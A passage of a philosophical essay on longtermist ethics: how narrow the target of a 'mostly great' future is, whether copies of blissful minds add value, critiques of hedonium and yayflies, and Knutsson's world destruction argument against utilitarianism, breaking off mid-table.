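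The result also depends on the whole future making a single draw of the five factors. If a thousand separate civilisations had equal resources and each made its own draw, good and bad luck would largely cancel out. Their combined total would be about 3 per cent of the maximum in nearly every future, and only about 4 per cent even at the 99.99th percentile. Almost every future would then count as mostly great, because the best feasible future would itself be so poor. The model therefore better fits a future in which one set of early decisions governs everything that follows than one in which many societies develop independently.

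### Correlated factors

A society that thinks carefully about digital minds may well think carefully about welfare and population too, so the factors would tend to be high or low together. In the extreme case, one uniform draw sets all five. Each factor's own distribution is unchanged, but the mean of the product rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and 13 per cent of futures are mostly great by the 99.99th-percentile definition. The target is no longer narrow, though the median future still scores only about 0.03. The narrowness therefore depends as much on the factors being independent as on multiplying them.

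Moorhouse accepts that correlation between the factors matters a great deal. In the comments on MacAskill and finm, he quotes a point from a later essay in the series, that the future can be far better in expectation if the factors are more closely correlated, even if none of them is higher on average. Correlation is therefore worth aiming for, but the toy model's numbers apply only if the factors are mostly independent.

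In the same discussion, Shulman objected to inferring from the model that there is a lot to gain by improving the future. If value really depends on a great many factors, the future looks terrible compared with the best one, but whatever anyone fixes, many other factors will still be wrong. A tenfold improvement could raise the future's value from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the optimum, which is still almost nothing. Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds that are not fragile, where better knowledge, bargaining and wealth lead people to get things right systematically, and the main task is to prevent a catastrophe such as a permanent, capricious dictatorship.

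MacAskill replied that this depends on the number of factors. He accepted the objection for a hundred factors but thought it might fail for five. With five, someone might be able to act in a world where all but one of them were already right, or improve them all together. He also said that Shulman's argument works if a good future is likely because people come to hold the best moral views and act on them, but not if a good future is easy only because the true morality is undemanding. Reaching 100 per cent of the optimum on one moral theory needn't matter as much as reaching it on another.

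### Worlds worse than nothing

The model multiplies numbers between 0 and 1, so no future in it can be worse than extinction. That leaves out a universe in which digital minds suffer or colonists spread miserable wildlife from star to star. Moorhouse has said that he and MacAskill set such futures aside to keep their argument focused, and that they don't think these futures are very unlikely or unimportant.

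The model can include futures worse than extinction if one factor, the quality of the lives in the future, runs from −1 to 1 while the other four stay between 0 and 1. Letting all five go below zero would not work, because two negative factors would multiply to a positive one. When only quality can be negative, half of all futures are worse than extinction and the mean value falls to zero, but the proportion of mostly-great futures falls only from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent.

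The repair makes a bigger difference to what counts as an improvement. Raising any factor makes the future better in the original model, but in the repaired one, raising a factor such as the number of settled galaxies makes the future better only if the lives there are good, and worse if they are bad.

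## A universe of identical blissful minds

A universe full of hedonium might contain the same blissful experience trillions of times over. This would be the best use of matter only if the last copy added as much value as the first. But identical minds might share a single experience, in which case copying a mind would produce no extra pleasure. Even if each copy has its own experience, repeating an experience might add less value than creating a different one.

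### One experience or two

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, considers two conscious brains that are identical down to the last atom. On the thesis he calls Duplication, they have two separate experiences. On the thesis he calls Unification, they have only one between them. The question is about the number of experiences, not the number of people, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two people might share a single experience.

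Bostrom defends Duplication, partly on ethical grounds. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so a hedonist would have no reason to object. Torturing someone would also add no pain if an exact copy of the victim's brain state existed somewhere else, which Bostrom finds far-fetched.

The problem is worse in a very large universe. Bostrom thinks the universe is quite likely infinite, and random physical processes have some chance of producing a human brain in any possible state. In an infinite universe, every such state would almost certainly exist somewhere, whatever anyone on Earth did. On Unification, nobody could then cause or prevent any human pleasure or pain. If the same is true of digital minds, building hedonium would add nothing. The best feasible future would be worth no more than extinction, so other futures could not be scored on a scale between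 the two.

Unification would also make it hard to learn from evidence. Measurements put the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe that contains every possible experience, some observers get a false reading of 3.1. Bostrom argues that a reading of 2.7 is still good evidence, because many more observers see 2.7 if that is the true temperature. But on Unification, observers with exactly the same experience count as one, so experiences of the two readings would be equally common whatever the true temperature was.

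Bostrom found only one published defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on opposite sides of an operating table. Surgeons swap matching parts, one at a time, until all the matter has changed sides. If you are one of these brains, no single swap moves you across the table, yet you end up on the other side, so Zuboff concluded that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that each lump of brain matter has its own experience throughout, whether we say that the brains moved or that they exchanged their matter.

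Duplication seems much the better supported of the two views, but it leaves the designers of hedonium with the problem of how to count experiences. Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that a computer can be conscious, and imagines slicing each of its wires and components lengthwise and slipping an insulator into the cut. He argues that there are two minds once the insulator is in place, because each half could then respond to different inputs. If each half could run on half the original current, the designers would have doubled the pleasure per joule without changing the experience. They could keep slicing until the parts became unreliable. Bostrom argues that even a computer with unreliable parts could, if it happened to run correctly, have a fraction of an experience, say 0.85, which would feel exactly like a whole one although there would be less of it.

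### Why repetition might add less

The number of experiences is a separate question from how much value each one adds. Suppose a thousand blissful minds differ only in the shade of grey of a wall they see. On Unification they have a thousand different experiences, and a hedonist would count each one in full. So even if Unification were true, engineers could fill the universe with nearly identical minds, as long as each differed in some small detail, such as the shade of the wall. Someone who thinks variety matters in itself would object to this almost as much as to exact copies.

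*Population ethics and the value of variety* compares ten people who are exactly alike with ten equally happy people who are all different, and finds the second group more valuable. MacAskill has the same intuition about much bigger populations. In Forethought's draft on the Saturation View, he compares a world of very different people, all with very good lives, with an equally large world of only copies of the first world's best-off person. He thinks the varied world is better, although nobody in it is better off than the copies.

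He also shows that two plausible principles together imply the opposite. According to Pareto, if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. According to Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare. Suppose the first world contains a thousand different people, one with a welfare of 100 and the rest with 90. In the second world, the same people all have 100 and are still different from each other, so Pareto implies that it is better than the first. The third world contains a thousand copies of the person who had 100 in the first. Its welfare levels are the same as the second world's, so Anonymity implies that it is just as good as the second, and therefore better than the first. If people can become happier without becoming alike, anyone who prefers the first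 world to the third should reject Anonymity.

MacAskill supports his intuition by imagining a moment more wonderful than anything people have felt. It never happens, because some other moment is very slightly better and the civilisation uses all its resources to repeat that one. To him this feels like a tremendous loss. He also thinks the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth, and that Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica. McGinn similarly argues in *The Value of a Life* that if two bird species had evolved separately into exactly the same form, losing one of them would be less bad than losing a species with no duplicate.

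These comparisons don't isolate the value of variety very well, because explorers, museum visitors and birdwatchers all enjoy things that are new or rare. One reader of Forethought's summary tried to exclude this enjoyment by imagining a polar bear walking a route no polar bear had walked before, with no effect on anyone's welfare. The reader didn't care that the route was new. Philosophers have also done little to test such intuitions. Baum and Owe (2024) note in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* that nearly all research on diversity concerns either biodiversity or social attributes such as race and gender.

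### A thousand parcels

Suppose a civilisation has a thousand parcels of resources, and each can hold one mind. One pattern of mind is worth 100, and there are thousands of others, all very different from one another, worth 90 each. If every further copy of a pattern counts half as much as the last, n copies of a pattern worth v are worth

v + v/2 + v/4 + … = 2v(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never reaches 2v, however many copies there are. The choice of plan then depends on how copies count:

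| How the thousand parcels go | Copies count fully | Each further copy counts half | Copies count for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the 100 pattern | 100,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 500 to the 100 pattern, 500 to different 90s | 95,000 | 45,200 | 45,100 |
| One to the 100 pattern, 999 to different 90s | 90,010 | 90,010 | 90,010 |

If copies count fully, the uniform plan is best, but the varied one achieves 90 per cent as much value. Under the other two rules, the varied plan is best, and the uniform one achieves about 0.2 or 0.1 per cent of the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that a future of identical lives, each optimised for wellbeing, could miss almost all the value if diversity matters.

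Even if each copy counted for 99 per cent as much as the one before, the best plan would have eleven copies of the 100 pattern and 989 different minds worth 90 each. A thousand copies of the 100 pattern would have only about 11 per cent of that plan's value.

MacAskill prefers a discount that hardly matters until there are a great many copies. In the version he describes in the Forethought draft, it might take about 10³⁶ copies to reach half the value that one kind of experience can contribute. A thousand copies would then count almost fully, and the uniform plan would be better. But if each mind needed one watt and every star were like the Sun, the reachable galaxies could run about 10⁴⁸ minds at once, far more than enough to exhaust the value of a single kind.

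### What a parcel is worth on its own

Separability fails once copies count for less. Suppose one parcel is still empty and the others contain no copy of the 100 pattern. Filling the empty parcel with that pattern adds 100, while filling it with a new 90 pattern adds only 90. If another parcel already contains the 100 pattern, a second copy adds 50 or nothing, so the 90 pattern is better. The ranking therefore depends on what is in a parcel that the choice doesn't affect. Parcels no longer have fixed value-efficiencies, and the civilisation has to look for the best collection of patterns instead of the single best pattern.

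Some philosophers accept this dependence. In *Value Holism*, Chappell denies that we can determine the value of a momentary state of affairs in isolation, and explores the value of diversity as one way to avoid the repugnant conclusion. McGinn even claims that the existence of people just like you can undermine the value of your life.

Another reader of Forethought's summary found this very hard to accept, because a deep and happy life could add almost nothing to the world if enough similar people existed elsewhere. Its value would also depend on facts that nobody could check, such as what distant aliens feel. MacAskill answers that each experience lowers the value only of very similar ones, so strangers usually make no difference to the value of a person's life. He thinks they should make a difference in the unusual cases where they do. If trillions of perfect replicas of ancient Egypt had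 already existed, it would seem natural to prefer creating something new.

An infinite universe is a problem for MacAskill's view, as it is for Unification. If infinitely many minds elsewhere have already had every kind of good experience, then on the simplest version of his view another happy mind adds nothing. He acknowledges in the Forethought draft that our universe may be like this. He leans towards measuring the quantity of each kind of experience with hyperreals, a number system that includes infinitely small numbers, so that the extra mind still makes an infinitesimal difference. The total view has the same problem, because adding a finite amount to an infinite total doesn't change it.

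### Many winning collections

If exactly two thousand patterns are worth 90, the civilisation can choose 999 of them in about 10⁶⁰⁰ ways, and all these collections tie for the best. But this doesn't make a mostly-great future likely. Suppose there are also 198,000 patterns worth 1 each. A civilisation that picked a thousand different patterns at random would get about ten good ones, and its collection would be worth about 1,900 in total, or 2 per cent of the maximum. To reach half the maximum, it would have to fill about half its parcels with patterns from the top 1 per cent.

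If variety matters, a civilisation would also have to make its minds different from one another. Suppose it repeats a single pattern everywhere, and that pattern has 90 per cent of the value of the best one. It gets 90 per cent of the maximum when copies count fully, but 0.2 per cent when each copy counts half as much as the last. Valuing variety therefore makes the target narrower for a civilisation inclined to uniformity.

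Discounting copies widens the target if it was narrow because one pattern was far better than the rest. Suppose the best pattern is worth 10,000 instead of 100, while the alternatives are still worth 90. If copies count fully, a thousand different patterns worth 90 each achieve less than 1 per cent of the maximum. If each copy counts half as much as the last, the best plan uses only seven copies of the best pattern and fills the other parcels with alternatives, for a total of about 109,000. A civilisation that never discovers the best pattern can then still achieve 82 per cent of the maximum. The discount limits how much one pattern can contribute, so it doesn't help if there are enough different patterns worth about 10,000 to fill all the parcels. There might be, if the space of possible minds is as large as Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose.

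The value of a universe of identical minds depends largely on how different two minds must be for the second to add much value. In MacAskill's toy model of nine kinds of experience, each experience also counts partly towards neighbouring kinds, so even a world of copies can get close to 6 out of a possible 9. A uniform future could therefore achieve most of the possible value. But he thinks a realistic model would need at least trillions of trillions of kinds, with each experience counting towards only a tiny fraction of them. Even a universe of varied and happy people might then fall far short of the best possible, if most kinds of good experience were unlike anything a human brain can have.

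### The monotony nobody feels

A simpler objection to a universe of copies is that it would be monotonous. The usual reply is that nobody would experience the monotony, because each mind has its experience without knowing about the others. If the experience were boring, its score would already be lower. One commenter on Forethought's summary argues that preferring the varied world counts variety twice, first as something people enjoy and then as a value of the world itself. The commenter thinks the preference disappears once we hold everyone's welfare fixed, though this is hard because nothing in human life resembles endless repetition without boredom.

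This seems right if the complaint is about welfare, but someone can value variety without thinking that anyone has to notice it. In the Forethought draft, MacAskill compares variety with the natural environment. If nature has value of its own, he argues, a change could benefit everyone slightly and still make the world worse. A hedonist can't accept this, because on hedonism nothing matters except how experiences feel. The hedonist therefore has to count the copies fully and rank the uniform plan best.

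Suffering is a harder test for people who do value variety. MacAskill compares a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture with one that contains only copies of its worst-off victim. He finds the varied hell worse, but is less sure of this than of the happy case. One of his readers would want less suffering, whether or not the tortures varied. If repeated pain is discounted in the same way as repeated pleasure, then under the halving rule a thousand identical minds, each suffering at −100, total −200, so every victim after the first few adds practically nothing. Bostrom's copied brain in pain is then a problem for this view as well as for Unification. MacAskill considers counting suffering fully and discounting only repeated goods, but in the example three copies of the suffering mind would then outweigh a thousand copies of the blissful one.

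## A looped moment of joy

Someone can dislike a universe of hedonium because the experience that the engineers repeat might not be worth much, even if they don't mind the repetition. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an anonymous 2022 post on the EA Forum, makes this argument. The author thinks that happy lives are good and that simulated happy lives might be good too, but that a civilisation that maximised pleasure would probably not create anything we would recognise as a happy life.

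Today, maximising the number of worthwhile lives and maximising total well-being go together, because anyone who wants to add pleasure to the world has to improve the lives of creatures that feel it or create more of them. Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste* seems to treat the two as the same goal. They may conflict if engineers learn to produce pleasure without the rest of a life.

### Proposals, castaways and butterflies

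In the author's first example, a man is about to propose to his girlfriend. Engineers simulate his state of mind and the experience of hearing her say yes, and run both on a loop. This probably takes much less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time.

How much the loop gains depends on how pleasant the rest of the relationship was. Suppose the moment lasts one minute and follows two years together, and every minute takes the same energy to simulate. Two years contain about a million minutes, so the loop can produce about a million proposals with the energy the whole relationship needs to produce one. But the man presumably enjoyed much of those two years. If his average minute was a tenth as pleasant as the proposal, the loop yields only ten times as much pleasure per joule as the relationship. The author also assumes that engineers could make simulated beings more or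 less as happy as they liked. They could then make the whole two years as enjoyable as the proposal, and the loop would save only the energy a mind needs to learn and form new memories.

The second example is about company. In the online game World of Warcraft, a hundred players who are far apart each need only a connection to the server, but a hundred in one place also need constant updates about each other, and the game slows down when more than about fifty are on screen. Similarly, a simulated person with company has to keep track of other people, who are more complicated than trees and rocks. The author suggests that simulated people living alone, like Robinson Crusoe, might therefore yield more total pleasure for the same computing power, even if each was a little less happy.

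Suppose that running a mind takes 100 units of energy, and keeping track of each acquaintance takes one more. If a thousand people all know each other, each needs 1,099 units, so they have to be about eleven times as happy as a Crusoe to be as efficient. But few people know a thousand others well. With ten friends each, they need only 110 units, and company is worth the energy if it makes them more than 10 per cent happier. But if engineers can make a Crusoe just as happy without friends, even one friend wastes energy.

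Finally, the author imagines learning that repeatedly simulating one excitable butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold would fill the universe with the most pleasure. The author would not conclude that anyone should do this. John Stuart Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The author prefers a mildly satisfied Socrates to an astronomical number of perfectly satisfied butterflies that each exist for a moment.

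The novelist Ned Beauman imagined something similar with real insects. In *Venomous Lumpsucker* (2022), a breeder creates the yayfly, a gnat that emerges from its cocoon already pregnant with hundreds of eggs. After laying them, it spends its last few hours flying towards the horizon in unimaginable joy. The breeder removed nearly all its other abilities to make room for pleasure, so it has no mouth and can't avoid predators.

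In *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, Schwitzgebel (2025) supposes that a hundred million yayflies a day take the same resources as one person, that each yayfly's life contains a millionth of the pleasure in a human life, and that the human life lasts 100,000 days. Over that time, the same resources could support ten trillion yayflies, with as much pleasure in total as ten million human lives. If there is only one chance in a thousand that yayflies feel anything, the expected pleasure still equals that of ten thousand human lives. (Schwitzgebel gives a thousand, but his assumptions imply ten thousand.) At those odds, supporting the person would produce more expected pleasure only if a yayfly's entire life contained less pleasure than an average person has in about a second.

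The philosopher Jeff Sebo calls this the "rebugnant conclusion": classical utilitarianism seems to prefer quadrillions of happy insects to billions of happy people.

### The prediction and the hypothetical

One of the forum post's two arguments rests on a prediction that the most efficient way to produce pleasure will look nothing like a happy life. Evolution did not select for the greatest possible capacity for pleasure, so human lives are very unlikely to be close to the best design for producing it.

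A hedonist could reply that pleasure requires consciousness, and that consciousness may require a sense of oneself as existing over time, beliefs that respond to evidence, or plans. Perhaps only living bodies can feel anything. Another possibility is that a God rewards people with extra resources for creating more embodied human lives. If any of these were true, maximising pleasure might involve creating lives much like ours.

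The author's other argument doesn't need the prediction. Suppose you agree that if the most pleasant universe contained nothing like a happy life, it would be worse than a universe full of happy lives. Then you don't think pleasure is the only thing that matters in itself, because if it were, the most pleasant universe would be best whatever it contained. This follows even if such a universe is never likely to exist.

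The author compares this with valuing GDP, a country's total output. If someone claims that GDP is what fundamentally matters, a critic might describe a country where GDP soars while welfare collapses. The defender could reply that this would never happen. But if they admit that raising GDP would be pointless in such a country, then GDP was never what they fundamentally cared about.

The comparison explains how the argument works, but it doesn't give a hedonist much reason to accept the first premise. Almost everyone already thinks of GDP as a measure of something useful, so nobody has to give up a serious theory to admit that it isn't valuable in itself. A hedonist who thinks the butterfly universe would be best can reject the premise without contradiction. The argument shows that people who are appalled by the butterflies aren't hedonists, even if they thought they were.

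A hedonist might also deny that the hypothetical case is possible. If pleasure just *is* a state that plays a certain role in an ongoing life, as water just is H₂O, then no momentary butterfly simulation could feel pleasure, however advanced the technology. This hedonist would dispute the author's assumption that the requirements of consciousness are contingent facts. But the hedonist may be wrong about consciousness, and can still ask what to value in that case. The author advises the hedonist to hold that pleasure counts only as part of something like a human life, instead of relying on a debatable theory of consciousness to rule out the butterflies.

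### Rich minds instead of loops

*Objections to Utilitarianism and Responses* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill 2023) describes four ways to answer the objection that utilitarianism has an unacceptable implication. A utilitarian can show that the theory doesn't have the implication, explain away the intuition that it is unacceptable, argue that rival theories face similar problems, or accept the implication.

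A hedonistic utilitarian who commented on the forum post called it the most compelling criticism they had come across, but tried to avoid its conclusion. The commenter thinks the quality of mental states is what matters, not "pleasure" in the ordinary sense, and guesses that the value a mind can experience grows faster than its computing resources. The best universe would then contain "interconnected minds growing and becoming capable of immensely rich experiences", with no loops.

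If this is right, it is a good answer to the prediction, though not to the hypothetical argument. It also doesn't widen the target. Suppose that a mind's happiness grows as the 1.5th power of its resources. A mind a trillion times as large as a human one would produce a million times as much happiness per unit of resources, so a universe of happy human-sized minds would achieve at most a millionth of the possible value. If the exponent were 1.1, such a universe would achieve at most 6 per cent.

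The commenter also reassured readers that they would think for a long time before turning the universe into anything, and would not impose a future that their allies rejected. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell similarly expects that hedonistic utilitarians in the effective altruism movement would not really replace wonderfully rich lives with hedonium, because they take seriously that their theory may be wrong. He notes that this is a reason not to worry about the utilitarians, though one could still worry about their theory. If the theory is right, their caution might lose nearly all the achievable value.

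### Why pure bliss leaves people cold

Pearce offers an explanation that could help weaken the objection. He observes that utilitronium appeals to almost no one, while at least some people like the idea of what he calls gradients of bliss. In such a life, even the low points are far better than anything people feel now, but moods still rise and fall in response to events.

Pearce thinks one reason is that people expect to lose their identity. If engineers turned your matter into utilitronium, the resulting bliss intuitively wouldn't be yours. If they only raised your usual level of happiness, you would seem to keep most of your values and memories. Pearce leaves open whether this difference is real or matters ethically. He also points out that people seldom complain that sexual ecstasy lasts too long, or regret losing their sense of self during it.

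If the coldness comes from imagining one's own conversion, it is poor evidence about the value of bliss in matter that was never a person. But this explanation doesn't fit the butterflies very well, because the forum post objects to them even when nobody has to become one.

A hedonist can also argue that nobody should trust intuitions about experiences that no human has had. Beauman's narrator says that a person could not really understand what it was like to be a yayfly. When we try to imagine a butterfly's bliss, we may picture a small insect on a flower, feel very little ourselves, and conclude that the butterfly feels very little too. We are also bad at imagining trillions of anything, so repeating the experience adds almost nothing to what we picture. A hedonist could reasonably say that someone who had felt the bliss would judge it differently.

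This reply gives some reason to doubt a firm verdict on yayflies, but it doesn't work for the looped proposal. Many people have felt that joy or something close to it, and can imagine it quite well. If they still think trillions of repetitions would be a poor use of the universe, the reason isn't that they underestimate the feeling.

Another commenter on the post had learned to enter jhanas, meditative states that can include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes, the commenter gets bored and is tempted to do something less pleasant, even though the pleasure is still as intense. The commenter has felt strong pleasure with little else going on, and the report suggests that people don't always want the most pleasure they can have, even when they could have it without giving anything up. A hedonist can answer that wanting to stop isn't the same as the experience being bad, or that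 boredom is an unpleasant feeling that engineers would leave out. The first answer weakens the claim that what people want, when they know what it's like, shows what is good for them. The second requires the hedonist to know which parts of the mind can be removed without spoiling the rest.

Hedonists can also defend their view by questioning moral intuitions in general. Chappell (2022), in *New Guest Essays on Hedonism*, recommends an essay by Neil Sinhababu that includes what he calls the reliability argument. Roughly, we reliably learn through introspection that pleasure is good, whereas other ways of forming moral beliefs have produced so much disagreement that we shouldn't rely on them. If so, we should give little weight to a feeling of distaste for butterfly simulations. But by introspecting on a pleasant feeling, I can learn at most that this feeling is good. The case for hedonium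 also depends on the claims that nothing else is good and that a trillion such feelings are a trillion times as good as one, and I can't learn either of these by introspection.

### Whether rival views do any better

Schwitzgebel invites readers who dislike the yayfly result to consider whether classical utilitarianism is mistaken. One reader replied that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the result, citing beneficentrism, Chappell's name for the view that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central projects. This view is much weaker than utilitarianism because it leaves room for rights, promises and special duties to one's family. But if pleasure is part of welfare, and more welfare is always better, beneficentrists also seem to have a strong reason to breed yayflies.

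Valuing other goods besides pleasure doesn't by itself remove the problem. Suppose someone also values friendship and gives a good human life a value of a million, of which only one unit comes from its pleasure. If a yayfly has a millionth as much pleasure as the human, a trillion yayflies match the value of one human life. On Schwitzgebel's figures, the resources for one human life could support ten trillion yayflies, which would be worth ten times as much if they were certain to be conscious. If their chance of being conscious is one in a thousand, their expected value is only a hundredth of the human life's, but this result depends on having assigned the human life a large enough value.

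A beneficentrist can avoid the rebugnant conclusion in ways that a classical utilitarian can't. She can deny that a yayfly's pleasure contributes to welfare in the same way as a person's, or limit how much small pleasures can add up to. So the reader has shown that the conclusion threatens many theories besides utilitarianism, but not that every theory on which welfare matters must accept it.

Preference-satisfactionists face a similar difficulty with minds like the lamp-watchers, whose only desire is easy to satisfy. According to the forum post, a being sophisticated enough to have preferences might prefer to go on existing, or not to have its memory reset, and ending it after its wish came true would then frustrate a preference. But the engineers could design the being without those preferences.

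### Accepting the butterflies

The last of the four strategies is to agree that the butterfly universe would be best. The hedonistic commenter is willing to do something like this if necessary: "Hedonistic utilitarianism does in fact entail many weird conclusions in the limit." Schwitzgebel reports that Sebo, though ambivalent, expects morality to seem stranger as we accept how large and varied the moral community is. Sebo also thinks the conclusion has less radical consequences in the short term. Wild insects probably suffer enormously in total because so many die young, and anyone who wants them to be happy probably needs to keep humans around to help.

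Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill point out that moral intuitions conflict, so any consistent theory must reject some of them. Accepting one strange result could be less bad than accepting the alternatives. People disagree about how much one strange result should count. According to the blog post *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, Huemer rejects utilitarianism because he thinks that an ethical theory has to make sense of a large number of particular cases, and that utilitarianism gets too many of them wrong. Someone who uses his method would count the butterflies as another such case, while someone who trusts simple principles more than verdicts on cases would not be much troubled by them.

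But a hedonist who accepts the butterflies can no longer use happy people to make the view attractive, or promise a future of friendship and art, because on this view only pleasure counts, whatever contains it. The forum post notes that writers on the long-term future nearly always describe it in terms of lives or people, and suggests that this is either an oversight or a sign that lives matter to them. It also warns that utilitarians are used to seeing their disagreements with common sense as improvements. They might come to regard caring about happy lives as a habit that was useful in primitive conditions, which is how they already regard caring about keeping one's hands morally clean.

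### Pleasure that belongs to a life

A utilitarian could instead say that pleasure is valuable only as part of something reasonably like a human life. The author accepts that this answers the objection, and would worry less about utilitarians controlling the future if they all held this view. But there must be a reason why pleasure has to belong to a life, and that reason may well imply that something other than pleasure is valuable about lives.

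The requirement conflicts with hedonism as philosophers usually understand it. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines hedonism as the view that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have been equally well off in every respect. If two minds feel the same hour of joy, but only one has plans and friendships, the hedonist has to say that their welfare is equal. A view that counts only that mind's joy is therefore not hedonist.

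If pleasure matters only in beings with beliefs, desires and long-term plans, the pleasure of a dog or a newborn baby might not count either. The utilitarian could choose a weaker test that dogs pass, but some engineered minds would pass it too.

In his comment, Chappell separates two questions. The first is what makes a life go well. Utilitarianism leaves this open, and Chappell favours an objective list of several goods, so he can reject the butterfly universe without rejecting utilitarianism. The second is whether happiness matters in itself, with people as its containers, or matters because it makes life better for individuals who themselves matter. He calls the first position utility fundamentalism and the second, which he recommends, welfarism.

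Welfarism might supply the missing reason for requiring a life. If happiness matters for the sake of an individual, then a moment of pleasure that belongs to nobody benefits nobody. But a butterfly seems to be a simple individual, so welfarism wouldn't exclude a universe of butterflies that live for a week. To exclude them, a welfarist has to add that their welfare is worth very little, and the natural way to justify that is with an objective list. In replying to Chappell, the author agreed that the objective-list view supports this claim better than hedonism does. Valuing knowledge in a human but not in a large language model seems easier than valuing pleasure in a human but not in a brief copy of one.

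### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You might believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it.

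The blog post *Hedonic Utilitarianism* (2024) combines a version of the machine with a "mouse brain utopia", in which engineers keep mouse brains in bliss for about ten years. It concludes from the machine that feelings lose their meaning when they have no connection to consequences in the real world. That may be what is wrong with the machine, but the cases differ in what they leave out:

| Case | Lasting person | Real company | False beliefs about the world |
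|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated society | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Simulated Crusoe | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| Experience machine | Yes | No | Yes |
| Looped proposal | No | No | Yes |
| Repeated butterfly | No | No | Hardly any beliefs |

The man in the loop thinks a woman has agreed to marry him, but there is no woman, so Nozick's objection applies to him. It applies less clearly to the butterfly, which isn't mistaken about anything important. Someone who objects to both may have two different reasons, one about contact with reality and the other about the kind of being that has the pleasure.

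Plugging in also means leaving one's family and unfinished work, so people might refuse because they are attached to the life they have. When engineers create a new butterfly, nobody has to leave anything, so the butterfly case is in one way a cleaner test.

The experience machine is also a weaker objection to adding up value than it is to hedonism. Suppose refusing to enter the machine is right because a year in it has only half the value of an equally pleasant year of real life. If the machine year takes a thousandth of the energy, it still yields 500 times as much value per joule. To show that the best arrangement isn't made of such experiences, an objector has to claim that they are worth almost nothing, or that no number of them could equal a real life. The remark about Socrates and the butterflies is one of these stronger claims.

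### The cheapest life that counts

If the objection succeeds, pleasure alone is the wrong thing to add up, but a view that adds up something richer still has a best arrangement. Suppose that butterfly simulations yield 1,000 units of pleasure per joule, ordinary happy lives yield 1, and the most efficient design that still qualifies as a life yields 50. On hedonism, a universe of ordinary happy lives achieves 0.1 per cent of the maximum value. If only pleasure within a life counts, the butterfly simulations count for nothing and the ordinary lives rise to 2 per cent of the maximum, which is still far from mostly great.

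The engineers would now look for the qualifying life that uses the fewest resources. If a life had to include a friend, a project and at least ten years of existence, they might create pairs of friends who finish the same easy project at the end of exactly ten years, and then replace them with another pair. People who rejected the looped proposal would probably dislike this one too.

They could make the test stricter, for example by requiring many relationships or a whole lifetime of discovery. This would probably widen the range of arrangements that do well, because the designs that pass would be more like ordinary good lives. If the most efficient of them yielded only 1.5 units per joule, ordinary happy lives would achieve two thirds of the maximum. But each extra requirement excludes more of the lives that people already value, starting with those of animals and young children. They could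 avoid an abrupt cut-off by counting lives by degree, so that a dog's pleasure counts for less than a person's but more than a butterfly's. The engineers would then look for the design with the best combination of pleasure, moral weight and low energy use.

Pearce suggests a compromise that he calls theoretically inelegant. A civilisation could keep an island, or an archipelago, for minds with gradients of bliss and fill the rest of the reachable universe with utilitronium. He thinks most people who dislike utilitronium would accept this, because they would not care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon into utilitronium.

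If the island were one galaxy out of 20 billion, the compromise would be nearly perfect for a hedonist, who would lose about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. It would be a disaster for someone who adds up happy lives and gives no value to utilitronium, because the island would achieve only one part in 20 billion of the possible value. People who don't think that an empty galaxy could have held trillions of good lives can easily accept that loss. Those who do would want a much larger share, and an even split would give each side about half of what it wanted.

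## Giving up a good world for the best one

Pearce's compromise would leave people an island to live on, but it isn't clear that a strict utilitarian should leave them one. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, defines traditional utilitarianism as the view that an act is right if and only if it results in at least as much welfare, with suffering subtracted, as any other available act. The theory combines the total view of outcomes with a duty to bring about the best one. If engineers could kill everyone and use the matter for something that contained more welfare, the theory seems to imply that they should. It also seems to imply that we should stake a wonderful future on a small chance of the best one.

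### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers first used mass killing as an objection to a different theory, negative utilitarianism, on which only reducing suffering matters. According to Knutsson, Ingemar Hedenius made the argument in Swedish in 1955, against his own view that no amount of good can make up for some evils. R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958, in a short note called *Negative Utilitarianism*. He imagined a ruler with a weapon that could instantly and painlessly destroy the human race. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would reduce suffering, and negative utilitarianism implies that the ruler would have a duty to use it. Smart thought we would surely call this wicked.

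Smart was replying to Karl Popper, who had proposed aiming at the least avoidable suffering instead of the greatest happiness. Popper also held that we should tolerate the tolerant and resist tyranny, and Smart's "benevolent world-exploder" seems to violate both principles. Smart answered that these two principles are justified only by other principles. For example, even a kindly tyranny is bad because it leads to misery in the long run, but no misery could follow the explosion.

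Smart thought ordinary utilitarianism did better than negative utilitarianism, because it counts the happiness in the lives the ruler would destroy. That is true of the weapon he described, but not if someone can replace the lost happiness with more. Knutsson quotes Dale Jamieson, who wrote in 1984 that a utilitarian seems unable to object to painlessly killing everyone alive if equally happy people take their place. Knutsson says the academic literature has barely mentioned this argument since, although philosophers still cite Smart's argument against negative utilitarianism.

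### Five ways to kill everyone

Knutsson collects two cases against negative utilitarianism and three against the traditional kind:

| Case | If nobody acts | What the killer does | Theory it is aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Life on Earth goes on | Kills everyone painlessly | Negative |
| Paradise with Suffering | A paradise continues, with some suffering that may be mild and brief | Kills everyone painlessly | Negative |
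| Traditional Utilitarian Elimination | The future contains more suffering than happiness | Kills everyone painlessly | Traditional |
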